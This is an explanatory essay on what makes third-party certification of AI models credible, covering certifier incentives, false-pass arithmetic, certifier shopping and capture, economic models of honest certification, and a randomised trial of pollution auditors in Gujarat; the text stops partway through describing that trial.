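# What makes third-party certification of AI models credible or hollow

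## What a certificate says and who stands behind it

In third-party certification, an outside body examines a product, process or company and vouches for it to people who cannot check for themselves. The body usually issues a document or a mark, such as the kosher symbol on a food packet or the safety mark on a kettle. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now obtain such seals too. Some seals convey a lot of information and others almost none, and a buyer who sees only the seal has trouble telling them apart.

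A hospital that licenses an AI model to draft letters to patients can tell within a week whether the letters read well. Even after a year, it will not know whether the model would help a determined attacker plan a cyberattack, or whether the developer really ran the safety tests it describes. An unsafe model would usually get through that year without an incident too. Economists call a property that buyers cannot judge before or after the purchase a credence quality, and buyers have to take somebody's word for it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) note in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* that users of AI systems are often in this position.

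*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) makes a finer distinction. It reserves "credence" for attributes that outsiders can establish by pooling many observations, such as bias in a system's decisions. It uses "Potemkin" for attributes that only insiders' information reveals, such as how thoroughly a developer tested a system. A patient researcher with an ordinary account could in principle document bias, but a certifier, like anyone else, needs access to the company's internal information to establish how much testing took place.

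When buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, the careful pay for safety work while the careless make similar claims and spend less. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to want credible audits. Audits solve this problem only if the auditor deserves more trust than the developer.

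### The chain, and who pays whom

In January 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it held a certificate for the way it manages its AI work (Anthropic, 2025). The *standard owner*, which writes the requirements, is two international organisations, ISO and IEC, and the standard is ISO/IEC 42001. The *certifier*, which checks a company against the standard and decides whether it may carry the seal, is the audit firm Schellman. The *accreditor*, which examines certifiers and decides whether they are competent and impartial, is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States. Anthropic is the *client*. The *relying parties* are the business customers, insurers, regulators and members of the public who act on the certificate without checking the facts themselves.

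*ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an explainer from ANAB's parent organisation, ANSI, describes the sequence from accreditor to certifier to certified company as a "chain of trust". The client pays the certifier, which pays the accreditor, and the relying party pays only indirectly, through the price of the product. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the international rulebook for certifiers of management systems, calls the client's payment "a potential threat to impartiality" and requires certifiers to document how they contain it.

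The fees certifiers pay to their accreditors attract less notice. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies Fee Schedule* (2018) sets an annual fee of S$2,000 per programme for certifiers, plus S$75 for every accredited certificate. SAAS (2026), which accredits certifiers for the workplace standard SA8000, charges them $10,000 for an initial application and $1,500 per auditor per day. It also charges a royalty of $44 a quarter for each active single-site certificate, with a minimum of $1,250 a quarter. An accreditor is unlikely to approve a bad certifier for the sake of S$75. But under schedules like these, it earns more when more certificates are in force, and its paying customers are the bodies it polices, so it has the same kind of conflict of interest as the certifiers.

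The conflict matters more when the certifier can't easily afford to lose the client. Italy's accreditor, ACCREDIA (2019), flags certifiers that work for a single client, or for one client that outweighs the rest. Certifiers of the most capable AI models would fit that description well, since only a handful of companies build those models.

The audited company customarily pays the auditor, but someone else could. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) explains that ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, treats commissioning the examination as a separate role, which a regulator or other third party can fill. Brown runs an AI audit firm and so has a stake in this market, but the standard itself separates the roles. Brundage and colleagues want the field to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies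 they audit, and call this urgent.

These parties are not always separate. In AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company both owns the standard and grants the certificate, while an outside auditor does the examining. Schellman (2026) became the first firm authorised to do these audits. Accreditors can get their own authority from government, contracts or acceptance in the market, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field. Across borders, they rely on recognising one another's work. The chain of examiners ends with Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which has run an arrangement for this recognition since 1 January 2026 and brought together the work of two older organisations, as IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies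 International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) reports.

### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation, self-declaration

People who write about AI use several of these words interchangeably, and Bogen (2025) warns in *Assessing AI* that this could make the words lose their meaning. The words mean different things, and a company with something to sell gains from blurring the differences.

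An **evaluation** measures or describes some property of a system. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems, which developers then fixed. An evaluation like this can be very useful even if it sets no standard for the model to pass or fail.

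An **audit** needs requirements set in advance, because the auditor gathers evidence and judges how far the client meets them. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. Brown observes that those audits handled procedure well enough (whether the platform has a risk process and follows its own policies) but struggled with the behaviour of the algorithms, because hardly any criteria for it existed. An auditor can check that a hiring system's selection rates stay within a stated tolerance across demographic groups, but not the bare claim that the system is fair.

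**Certification** may follow, in which a third party attests that the client has met the requirements. Anthropic's certificate is an example. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), infers that an independent evaluation must come before certification. It adds that certification becomes licensing where the law requires a certificate before release.

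In **accreditation**, another body certifies the certifier. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March that ANAB had accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditors in Britain and the Netherlands had already done so.

A **self-declaration** is the client's own statement that it meets the requirements. When Anthropic announced its certificate, it also cited its Responsible Scaling Policy and voluntary commitments as signs of responsible development, but for those it relied on its own word. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an external consultant's work still counts as first-party if the consultant acts for the provider and under its control. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user of the product.

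It also matters what the certifier examined. A certificate on a *model* would cover how that model behaves. The nearest example is for a product built with AI. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to accounting firms, obtained AIUC-1 certification for its agents. A certificate on a *management process*, such as ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company handles risk. Under the ISO/IEC rulebook, it demonstrates among other things that the company's system can consistently achieve "its stated policy and objectives", so the company sets part of the standard it is judged against. Brown notes that a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs. A certificate on an *organisation* covers the company's conduct more broadly. One of the seven AI programmes that Cihon and colleagues surveyed in 2021 was a Danish label, then in development, for companies'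 IT security and data ethics, including algorithmic bias. None of the seven certified management processes, the type of certification Anthropic obtained four years later.

A certificate's *scope* is the model version, risks, practices and period it covers. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 covers four named services, so customers learn nothing from it about any other AWS service. The period matters more for AI than for household appliances. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Even within its scope, a certificate is no guarantee, because auditors check only samples and the ISO/IEC rulebook leaves the client responsible for meeting the standard.

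### How far a seal should move a belief

A certificate is informative to the extent that it should change what someone relying on it believes. Suppose that 70% of AI models meet some safety standard, that every developer applies for certification, and that 95% of the models that meet the standard pass. Suppose also that 20% of the models that do not meet the standard receive certificates anyway, which we call *false passes*.

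Out of 1,000 models, 700 meet the standard and 665 of those pass. Of the 300 that fall short, 60 pass as well. That makes 725 models with a seal, of which 665 deserve it, or about 92%. A buyer who knew only the general rate should have been 70% confident; the seal justifies 92%. Now let 80% of the substandard models pass. The certifier hands out 905 seals, 665 of them deserved, and the buyer's confidence should rise only to about 73%. In general, if *f* is the false-pass rate,

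probability that a sealed model complies = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × *f*).

| False-pass rate | Probability of compliance with a seal | Probability of compliance after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 11% |
| 20% | 92% | 13% |
| 50% | 82% | 19% |
| 80% | 73% | 37% |
| 95% | 70% | 70% |

The ratio between the two pass rates determines how well a certificate distinguishes good models from bad ones. At a false-pass rate of 20%, a good model is 4.75 times as likely to pass as a bad one; at 80%, it is only about 1.2 times as likely. In the last row, good and bad models pass equally often, so the certificate does not help distinguish them, even though the certifier still turns away one applicant in twenty and can cite those refusals as evidence of rigour.

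The right-hand column shows that a lax certifier's refusals remain informative even when its seals are nearly uninformative, since a model that fails an easy examination probably has serious problems. But this holds only if every developer applies. In a voluntary scheme, some models lack a seal because their developers never applied, and outsiders cannot distinguish these from models that were refused.

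The share of models that comply before certification also matters. If only 30% comply, the same certifier with a false-pass rate of 20% gives a certified model only a 67% chance of complying. For AI models, nobody has a firm figure for the share that comply, and the relying party seldom knows the false-pass rate either. A buyer who assumes a false-pass rate of 20% when the true rate is 80% will be 92% confident where 73% is warranted, and won't discover the mistake before discovering the model's defects. The certifier's quality is itself a credence quality, which is why accreditors exist.

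Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether people adjust their beliefs in this way. Participants worked through three kinds of task and could delegate each decision to an AI system they chose from a pool of ten, some of them bad. In one condition they saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, so a bad system could look good but a good one never looked bad. In the terms used here, the label had false passes but no false refusals. With this partial label, people avoided bad systems well enough to offset a doubling in their number, though the benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the pool. Even people with full information delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The result is mildly encouraging about people's ability to use an imperfect signal, but the setting was easier than certification because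 the accuracy scores were true and no certifier had a reason to skew them.

### Shopping, capture and dilution

*Certifier shopping* is a client's choosing or changing its certifier to get a favourable verdict. It can do damage even when every certifier is honest. Suppose that each certifier passes a substandard model 20% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that a client may try three in turn and publish only a success. A substandard model then has a 49% chance of being certified (one minus 0.8 cubed). If every client does this, the seal justifies 83% confidence instead of 92%. Real errors are less independent, since every certifier would catch a glaring defect, so this estimate is closer to an upper limit on the harm from repeated attempts alone. The larger worry is that certifiers may become lenient to avoid losing clients. The ISO/IEC rulebook lists the threat of being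 replaced among the dangers to impartiality, and Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for auditors.

*Capture* occurs when a certifier or standard owner comes to serve the clients it is meant to check. It can happen without the client going to another certifier. Income from the client can cause it, and so can long familiarity, when an auditor starts to trust people instead of looking for evidence. A captured certifier passes models that fail the standard, which raises the false-pass rate. A captured standard owner lowers the standard until the same models pass honestly. This is harder to detect, and the false-pass rate measured against the new standard may even fall. Cihon and colleagues call the first failure "symbol-substance decoupling", in which the certificate misdescribes the client, and the second "means-ends decoupling", in which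 the client meets the criteria but the criteria do not achieve the scheme's purpose. The arithmetic above covers only the first, because it gives the probability that a model meets the standard, however good or bad the standard is.

*Label dilution* is a seal's loss of meaning as standards fall or similar-looking seals multiply. Suppose one certifier passes 20% of the bad models it examines and another passes 80%. Each examines half of the good models and half of the bad ones, and buyers cannot tell their seals apart. Either seal then justifies about 82% confidence that a model is good. Buyers trust the strict certifier's clients less than they should and the lax certifier's clients more than they should, and a developer that doubts its model would pass the stricter examination has good reason to choose the lax certifier.

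## Economic models of a certifier's incentives

A certifier's false-pass rate depends partly on its skill and partly on what it gains by being strict or lax. Economists have modeled these incentives. Their models include a client that knows more about its product than buyers do, a certifier that can examine the product, and buyers who pay what they believe it is worth. The models lead to different conclusions on some important questions, such as whether competition among certifiers helps, because they differ in a few assumptions.

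### An honest certifier that reveals little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studies a certifier that announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish, and always keeps to both. The client, which knows its own quality, decides whether to apply, and buyers then bid based on what the certifier publishes. Lizzeri shows that in a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the market's value.

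Suppose that the quality of clients' products is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that buyers pay the quality they expect, and that examinations cost nothing. If the certifier publishes each product's exact quality, it does best to charge 0.25. Half of the clients apply, and it earns 0.125 per client in the market. Now suppose that it gives everyone who pays the same seal, which reveals nothing about quality. Buyers pay 0.5 for a sealed product, because that is the average. If they also assume that any product without a seal is worthless, every client will pay up to 0.5 for one, so the certifier can earn four times as much as it did by publishing exact quality.

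Some products may be worth less than nothing to buyers because they do harm. The certifier sets a minimum standard to exclude them, since they would lower the price of everything that carries its seal. But it has no reason to distinguish excellent products from barely acceptable ones above that standard. Clients buy the seal because buyers penalize products that lack it. For example, a company that requires every AI supplier to hold a certificate creates demand for certificates, however little they reveal.

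Lizzeri finds that competition can end this arrangement and lead certifiers to reveal everything. A client with quality 0.9 gets only 0.5 for a product with the uninformative seal, so it would prefer a rival certifier that published exact results. Once the best clients leave, the average quality of the products with that seal falls, and the next-best clients have reason to leave too. Lizzeri's result assumes that certifiers publish what they promised, so they compete only over which disclosure rule to adopt.

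In Lizzeri's model, clients also cannot change the quality of their products. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets them choose it. Clients then make better products with a certifier than without one, but worse products than they would if buyers could see quality for themselves.

### What a false pass costs the certifier

Suppose now that the certifier can break its word. It earns an honest profit of *π* in every period, and a client offers it a one-time gain *B* for a false pass. The gain could be a bribe, a consulting contract or the money the certifier saves by skipping the tests. With probability *p*, relying parties find out and never trust the certifier again. The certifier values a dollar of next period's profit at *d* dollars today (*d* is its discount factor), so its future honest profits are worth

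*dπ* + *d*²*π* + *d*³*π* + … = *dπ* / (1 − *d*).

A certifier that refuses keeps all of this. One that accepts gets *B* but keeps its future profits only with probability 1 − *p*. It therefore refuses as long as

*B* ≤ *p* × *dπ* / (1 − *d*).

This is the honesty condition, and most of the models below are variations on it. With an honest profit of 2 per period, the largest gain that the certifier refuses is:

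| Chance of detection | *d* = 0.8 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 100% | 8 | 18 | 38 |

In the middle column, a certifier will risk its reputation for less than half of one period's profit if the chance of detection is 5%, but will require four and a half periods' profit if the chance is 50%.

For AI safety, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Before a certifier loses business over a false pass, the model's defect must surface, somebody must establish that the model fell short of the standard when the certifier passed it, people must blame the certifier as well as the developer, and relying parties must leave. If each of these steps has an even chance, *p* is about 6%. Delay weakens the penalty further. If exposure comes five periods late, the certifier collects its usual profits in the meantime, and the largest gain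 it would refuse at 50% detection falls from 9 to about 5.3.

A back-check, in which someone else re-examines a sample of the certifier's cases, raises *p* directly. If it reliably exposes false passes and covers a quarter of all cases, the certifier in the middle column refuses gains of up to 4.5, even if nothing ever goes wrong in public. A fine adds to what the certifier loses when caught, but it may also reduce trust in certifiers. *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, by Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, finds in its model that where clients need a certificate almost regardless of price, third parties trust certifiers less if certifiers are made more liable for mistakes. Making the client liable for its own misstatements increases trust.

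A client often doesn't need to offer a certifier anything for a false pass, because its willingness to leave is enough. Suppose that a certifier has *n* equal clients, each worth *V* in future profits, and that a client it refuses leaves for good. Refusing one client leaves the certifier with (*n* − 1)*V*. Granting a false pass leaves it with *nV* unless the pass is detected, which happens with probability *p* and wipes out all its future profits. Refusal is therefore at least as profitable on average when *p* × *n* is at least 1. That requires 20 clients if the chance of detection is 5%, and two if it is 50%. This makes the worry of Italy's accreditor about certifiers that depend on a single client somewhat more precise. For a certifier that worked only for five leading AI developers, the chance of detection would have to be at least 20%.

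### Why honest certification is expensive

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out what the honesty condition implies for fees. A new client arrives each period, again with a quality between 0 and 1. Before examining the product, the certifier may offer the client the top grade in exchange for a bribe. The client can decline and insist on an honest examination at the posted fee *F*. Buyers discover the true quality after use, and once they catch the certifier giving a false grade, they treat everything it endorses as worthless.

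Because the deal comes before the examination, a dishonest certifier can also skip the examination and save its cost. This saving was the main temptation in a German scandal that Strausz cites. In January 2002, the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unsound tests for BSE (mad cow disease).

An uncertified product sells for *F* in this market and a top-graded one for 1, so a client that would not otherwise seek a certificate will pay a bribe of up to 1 − *F*. If an examination costs *c*, the honest profit per period is (1 − 2*F*)(*F* − *c*), where the first factor is the share of clients that apply. Some of a bribe's value may be lost on the way, for example when it takes the form of favours instead of cash, so let *λ* be the fraction that reaches the certifier. Strausz's condition for honesty then becomes

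*λ*(1 − *F*) ≤ *d*(1 − 2*F*)(*F* − *c*) / (1 − *d*),

which is the honesty condition with a detection chance of 100%.

If competition drives the fee down to the cost of an examination, the right-hand side is zero and any bribe is enough to corrupt the certifier. Suppose examinations are free, bribes come in cash and *d* is 0.9. A sole certifier stays honest only if it charges at least 0.13. If two certifiers split the market evenly, each has half as much to lose, and no fee can keep them honest. If certifiers are more patient (*d* = 0.95), two can stay honest, but each must charge at least 0.12, compared with 0.06 for a sole certifier. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly. Price competition ends with one certifier serving everyone at the lowest credible fee, because buyers know that a certifier charging less would cheat.

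Strausz's most surprising result is that honesty can require a fee even higher than a monopolist would choose. Raising the fee slightly above the monopolist's level barely reduces profit, but it lowers the largest bribe that clients will pay. The result is correct but matters little in the example just given, where it applies only if *d* is between 0.854 and 0.857. The need for a healthy profit margin and plenty of future business applies much more generally.

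The same reasoning explains why companies might want an outside certifier. Suppose several long-lived companies take turns selling, and each vouches for its own products. With three companies, each needs a discount factor of at least 0.874 for its word to be credible. With ten, the minimum rises to 0.960 because each company waits longer for its next sale. A single certifier that serves them all needs only 0.854, because honesty brings it future rewards from every client, while it can take only one bribe at a time.

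All of this assumes that buyers always discover false grades. If they catch only one in ten, the lowest discount factor that sustains honesty rises from 0.854 to 0.983. A certifier that would have stayed honest while discounting next period's profits by 14% now stays honest only if it discounts them by less than 2%. Buyers in Strausz's model learn a product's quality by using it, but buyers of AI models mostly don't learn about safety that way. The model therefore explains well why certifiers need something to lose, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting reputation alone to keep AI certifiers honest.

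It also complicates the case for rules on auditor independence. After the collapse of Enron, whose auditor Andersen had certified false accounts, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting in the United States. Strausz objects that this may make capture more likely, because it reduces the future income an auditor would lose by cheating. The objection holds for income the auditor loses when the public catches it cheating. But a client can also withdraw a consulting contract to punish an honest auditor, and then the contract counts as part of *B*, on the other side of the inequality. The model alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

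Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that a certifier can reduce the threat of capture by disclosing less precise results, because this limits the bribes that clients can offer. If the certifier only issues a pass, nobody can bribe it for a top grade. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers report quality, observes that Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety certifier, typically keeps exact test results confidential and publishes only the pass. A pass/fail seal like this may be a way of extracting fees, as in Lizzeri, a defence against bribery, or both, and its form alone does not show which.

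### Reputation that is built and then spent

In Strausz's model, buyers trust a certifier completely until they catch it lying. In reality, trust grows with a track record, and a certifier can profit by exploiting the trust it has built. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) ask whether concern for reputation is enough to discipline credit rating agencies, which grade the risk of bonds and similar investments. Critics blamed the agencies for lax ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies replied that laxity would have been too dangerous for their reputations.

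In the model, a single agency rates one issue after another, and investors do not know whether it is committed to honesty or only acting honestly for now. Ratings that prove accurate increase their trust, which makes the agency's endorsement worth more to issuers. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, summarise how this can lead to a cycle in which the agency reports accurately to build its reputation, then exploits it by collecting fees for inflated ratings.

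The honesty condition explains the turning point. When investors are unsure whether an agency is honest, another accurate rating can increase their trust considerably. When they are already 99% sure, another accurate rating adds almost nothing, while the agency can charge the most for a false one. The agency therefore has the most to gain from cheating when its record is best. A long clean record is still evidence of honesty, since some certifiers are committed to it, but it is weaker evidence about the next verdict than it seems, especially if that verdict is worth far more than earlier ones.

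In Mathis and colleagues' model, the agency also has weaker reasons to be truthful when more of its business comes from complex products, the kind that put its reputation at risk. On this view, an accounting firm that certifies AI as a sideline may be safer than a specialist with no other income, provided that a scandal over AI would also hurt the firm's main business. As a remedy, Mathis and colleagues advocate a "platform-pays" system, in which an intermediary platform pays the agency, so the issuer no longer pays it directly.

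In a simple two-period version of their model, Bolton and colleagues also find that an agency inflates its ratings in the first period if it values second-period business less than current business. Honesty is therefore profitable at the start of a boom, when future business is worth a lot, but not near the end. A young, fast-growing market for AI certificates might thus produce honest certifiers for some years without showing that they would stay honest once growth slowed.

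### Shopping and hidden rejections

A client can also get a favourable verdict by choosing among honest certifiers. Lerner and Tirole, in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, model a company that picks a certifier to examine its technology before users decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the company relative to the users. Lerner and Tirole find that companies with more attractive technologies choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users. A friendly certifier's endorsement would not persuade users to adopt a weak technology, so the company behind it needs a tough certifier.

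On this account, choosing a friendly certifier does not prove that a product is bad. It may even indicate that the client had little need to persuade users, as might be true of a leading AI developer. But the argument holds only if users know how friendly each certifier is and discount its endorsement accordingly.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models buyers who do no such discounting. According to *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013), every agency in that model gives an unbiased forecast, but the seller publishes only the ratings it likes, and naive buyers take them at face value. Published ratings become more inflated as the agencies' errors grow. Suppose two agencies independently rate a product, and each is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The seller can publish a rating that is too high three-quarters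 of the time, and both ratings are too low the other quarter, so the published rating is on average 5 points too high. If the errors double, so does this bias. Tests of new and poorly understood products tend to have large errors, so sellers gain most from ratings shopping on the products that buyers most need help judging.

The same thing happens to a pass/fail seal, as in the earlier example of three secret attempts. If compliant models again pass 95% of the time and substandard ones 20%, then after *n* independent attempts a substandard model gets a seal with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ and a compliant one with probability 1 − 0.05ⁿ.

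| Attempts allowed | Substandard models that get a seal | Probability of compliance with a seal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 92% |
| 2 | 36% | 87% |
| 3 | 49% | 83% |
| 5 | 67% | 78% |
| 10 | 89% | 72% |

The confidence that a seal supports falls back towards the 70% that buyers would have assumed without it. It would stay at 92% only if all certifiers made the same mistakes, for instance because they all ran the same tests. One lax certifier is worse than many attempts with strict ones. If one of three certifiers passes 80% of substandard models, 87% of substandard models get a seal from at least one of the three, and a seal that buyers cannot trace to its issuer supports only 73% confidence.

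Most of the harm comes from hiding earlier refusals from buyers. If buyers could see the whole record, they would be 92% confident that a model that passed at the first attempt was compliant. Their confidence would fall to 41% for a model that passed after one refusal and to only about 4% for one that passed after two, because a compliant model very rarely fails twice.

Farhi and colleagues explain why certifiers don't publish refusals, using a model in which certifiers differ in strictness. A strict certifier confirms that a product is of high quality, and a lenient one only that it is not terrible. The client is unsure of its own quality and can try one certifier per period. Repeated tests of the same kind always agree, so a refused client gains nothing by applying to an equally strict certifier. Clients therefore try the strictest certifier first and move to more lenient ones if refused.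 In this model, a certifier that published its refusals would lose applicants to one that kept them secret.

Farhi and colleagues write that what matters for hidden refusals is "that the sellers choose their certifiers, not that they pay them". In their model, certifiers hide refusals even if they charge buyers. College admission tests in the United States fit the argument, because the colleges, as buyers, have more say over which test applicants take, and the tests historically disclosed earlier attempts. When the College Board let applicants withhold some SAT scores in 2009, critics suspected that it feared losing business to the rival ACT, which had long allowed this. For AI, the argument implies that paying auditors from a common fund would not solve the problem of hidden refusals if developers could still pick the auditor.

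Keeping refusals secret can leave clients worse off. Suppose that half of the products that are not terrible are worth 10 and half are worth 4, and that a period's delay costs 10% of the price. If every client goes straight to the lenient certifier, every product sells for 7. A client that secretly tries the strict certifier first sells for 10 half of the time and otherwise sells a period later for 7, which averages 8.15 after the cost of delay. Every client therefore tries the strict certifier first, and buyers realize that any product with the lenient seal has failed the strict examination, so they pay only 4 for it. Clients then average 6.80 after the cost of delay, less than the 7 they would get if they all went straight to the lenient certifier.

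If a regulator forces certifiers to publish refusals, a client that tries the strict certifier first can expect 6.80, and one that goes straight to the lenient certifier can expect 7. Clients choose the lenient one and are better off, but buyers can no longer tell the products worth 10 from those worth 4. Farhi and colleagues show that mandatory disclosure never hurts clients as a group, while buyers may gain or lose. They add that the case for disclosure would be stronger with naive buyers. It would also be stronger where certifiers make independent mistakes, as in the table, because buyers then lose useful information when they cannot see failed attempts.

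Taking the choice away from clients also has a drawback. *Certification in Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2012) compares certification requested by sellers with certification requested by buyers. Buyers use certification to inspect quality, while sellers, who already know the quality, use it to signal, so a seller's willingness to be examined is itself informative. The paper finds that, other things being equal, society is better off when the seller requests certification. This is compatible with the concern about shopping for certifiers, because a developer could decide whether to apply while someone else chooses the certifier.

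### Competing labels

Buyers often know that a product has a label without knowing how demanding the label is. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) models buyers who use the label to judge the product and the product to judge the label. Suppose a new AI safety seal is equally likely to be strict, so that only safe models get it, or worthless, so that every model does. If the seal appears on a model from a developer whose models buyers believe are safe 90% of the time, their confidence that the model is safe rises to 95%, and they still see nearly a 50% chance that the seal is strict. If the only model with the seal instead comes from a developer whose models they believe are safe 30% of the time, their confidence in the model rises to just 46%, and they see only a 23% chance that the seal is strict.

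When buyers are unsure how strict a seal is, it is least convincing on a product they didn't expect to be good, and certifying a disreputable client makes it less convincing for other clients. Harbaugh and colleagues find that adding more labels of uncertain strictness worsens the confusion and can make labels less informative. Good developers then have less reason to seek a demanding label, because buyers won't give them full credit for it.

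In *Competing Environmental Labels*, Fischer and Lyon (2014) consider a campaign group and an industry association that each set a standard. Even when both labels are perfectly understood and free of error, the environment may gain less from the two together than from the campaign group's label alone. An easier label can bring in companies that would have done nothing, but it also gives companies that would have met the harder standard a cheaper way to look green. Whether the second label helps depends on which group of companies is larger and how much each changes its behaviour. An easy AI safety standard would involve the same trade-off.

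### When competition among certifiers helps

Competition forces certifiers to reveal more in Lizzeri's model, where they cannot lie. Strausz's certifiers can lie, and competition cuts the profit margins that keep them honest until only one certifier is left. The two results are compatible because they rest on these different assumptions. Lizzeri's is the better guide when someone checks certifiers' work closely enough that false passes are rare. If certifiers can lie and expect to get away with it, extra competitors mostly reduce what each would lose by being caught.

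Bolton and colleagues' model gives a third result, that competition can do harm even when every agency is truthful. An issuer has an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each rating agency posts a fee, receives an imperfect signal of the investment's quality and shows the issuer its proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand these incentives, and others take ratings at face value. As in the honesty condition, an agency inflates its rating when the fee exceeds what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. But if agencies would be equally truthful with or without a competitor, the market works better with one agency than with two, because an issuer with two ratings can ignore the unfavourable one and publish the favourable one, and trusting investors then overpay.

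Two rating agencies do better than one only if the two would be truthful and a single agency would not. Bolton and colleagues find this possible when reputation costs are fixed from outside the model, but not in their two-period version, where the cost of lying is the loss of future fees. In their earlier work on banks that advise customers about the banks' own products, by contrast, competition clearly reduced the incentive to oversell. Those banks were competing to stand out to customers, whereas a rating agency competes for the issuer, which may buy a second favourable rating.

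In the same model, the number of agencies is not itself the problem. If issuers had to buy a rating from both agencies whatever the result, neither agency would gain by inflating its ratings, no issuer could shop for a better one, and investors would have all the information available. In the pass/fail example, the seal supports 87% confidence that a model is compliant when the client can choose between two certifiers and hide a refusal. That figure rises to 98% if the client must pass both and their errors are independent, but nearly 10% of compliant models are then turned away instead of 5%.

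Bolton and colleagues point out a problem with reforms that require issuers to pay in advance. An agency that gets its fee regardless of the verdict has no reason to flatter the client, but it also has less reason to spend money on getting the verdict right. If nobody can observe how carefully it works, it will do as little as possible. Bolton and colleagues therefore want a regulator to oversee the agencies' methods as well.

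## Experiments and natural experiments on auditors

Researchers can count false passes only if they have a second, trustworthy measurement of whatever the certifier examined, and most markets provide none. Industrial pollution is an exception, because another team can return to the same chimney or drain a few days later and repeat the readings. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues used such readings to check how honest environmental auditors were in Gujarat, India. They also ran a randomised trial of a different way of hiring and paying the auditors.

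### Auditors whom plants choose and pay

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to file a yearly audit, and most of those in the study's size range hired and paid a private firm for the audit. A team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and the air, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had strong formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and a plant that filed no audit risked closure.

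In practice, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples they reported. The regulator expected the reports to be inaccurate and gave them little more than a formal review.

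Late in the trial's second year, the researchers sent independent engineers to plants that were still under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit for particulate matter in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator had set the limit at a level that suited them, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. The auditors were apparently inventing figures low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. They seem to have done this even for some very clean plants, perhaps because it was cheaper to invent an ordinary pass than to document an excellent one.

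Across all pollutants, 56% of the engineers' readings were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors'. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, they passed 65% of the readings that should have failed. A regulator who knew that 56% of readings complied could then be only 66% confident that a reading passed by an auditor did. For particulate matter, a pass raised that confidence from 41% to 44%.

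### The trial

All 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, entered the trial. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small margin.
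- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. These colleges never audited this class of plant themselves, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

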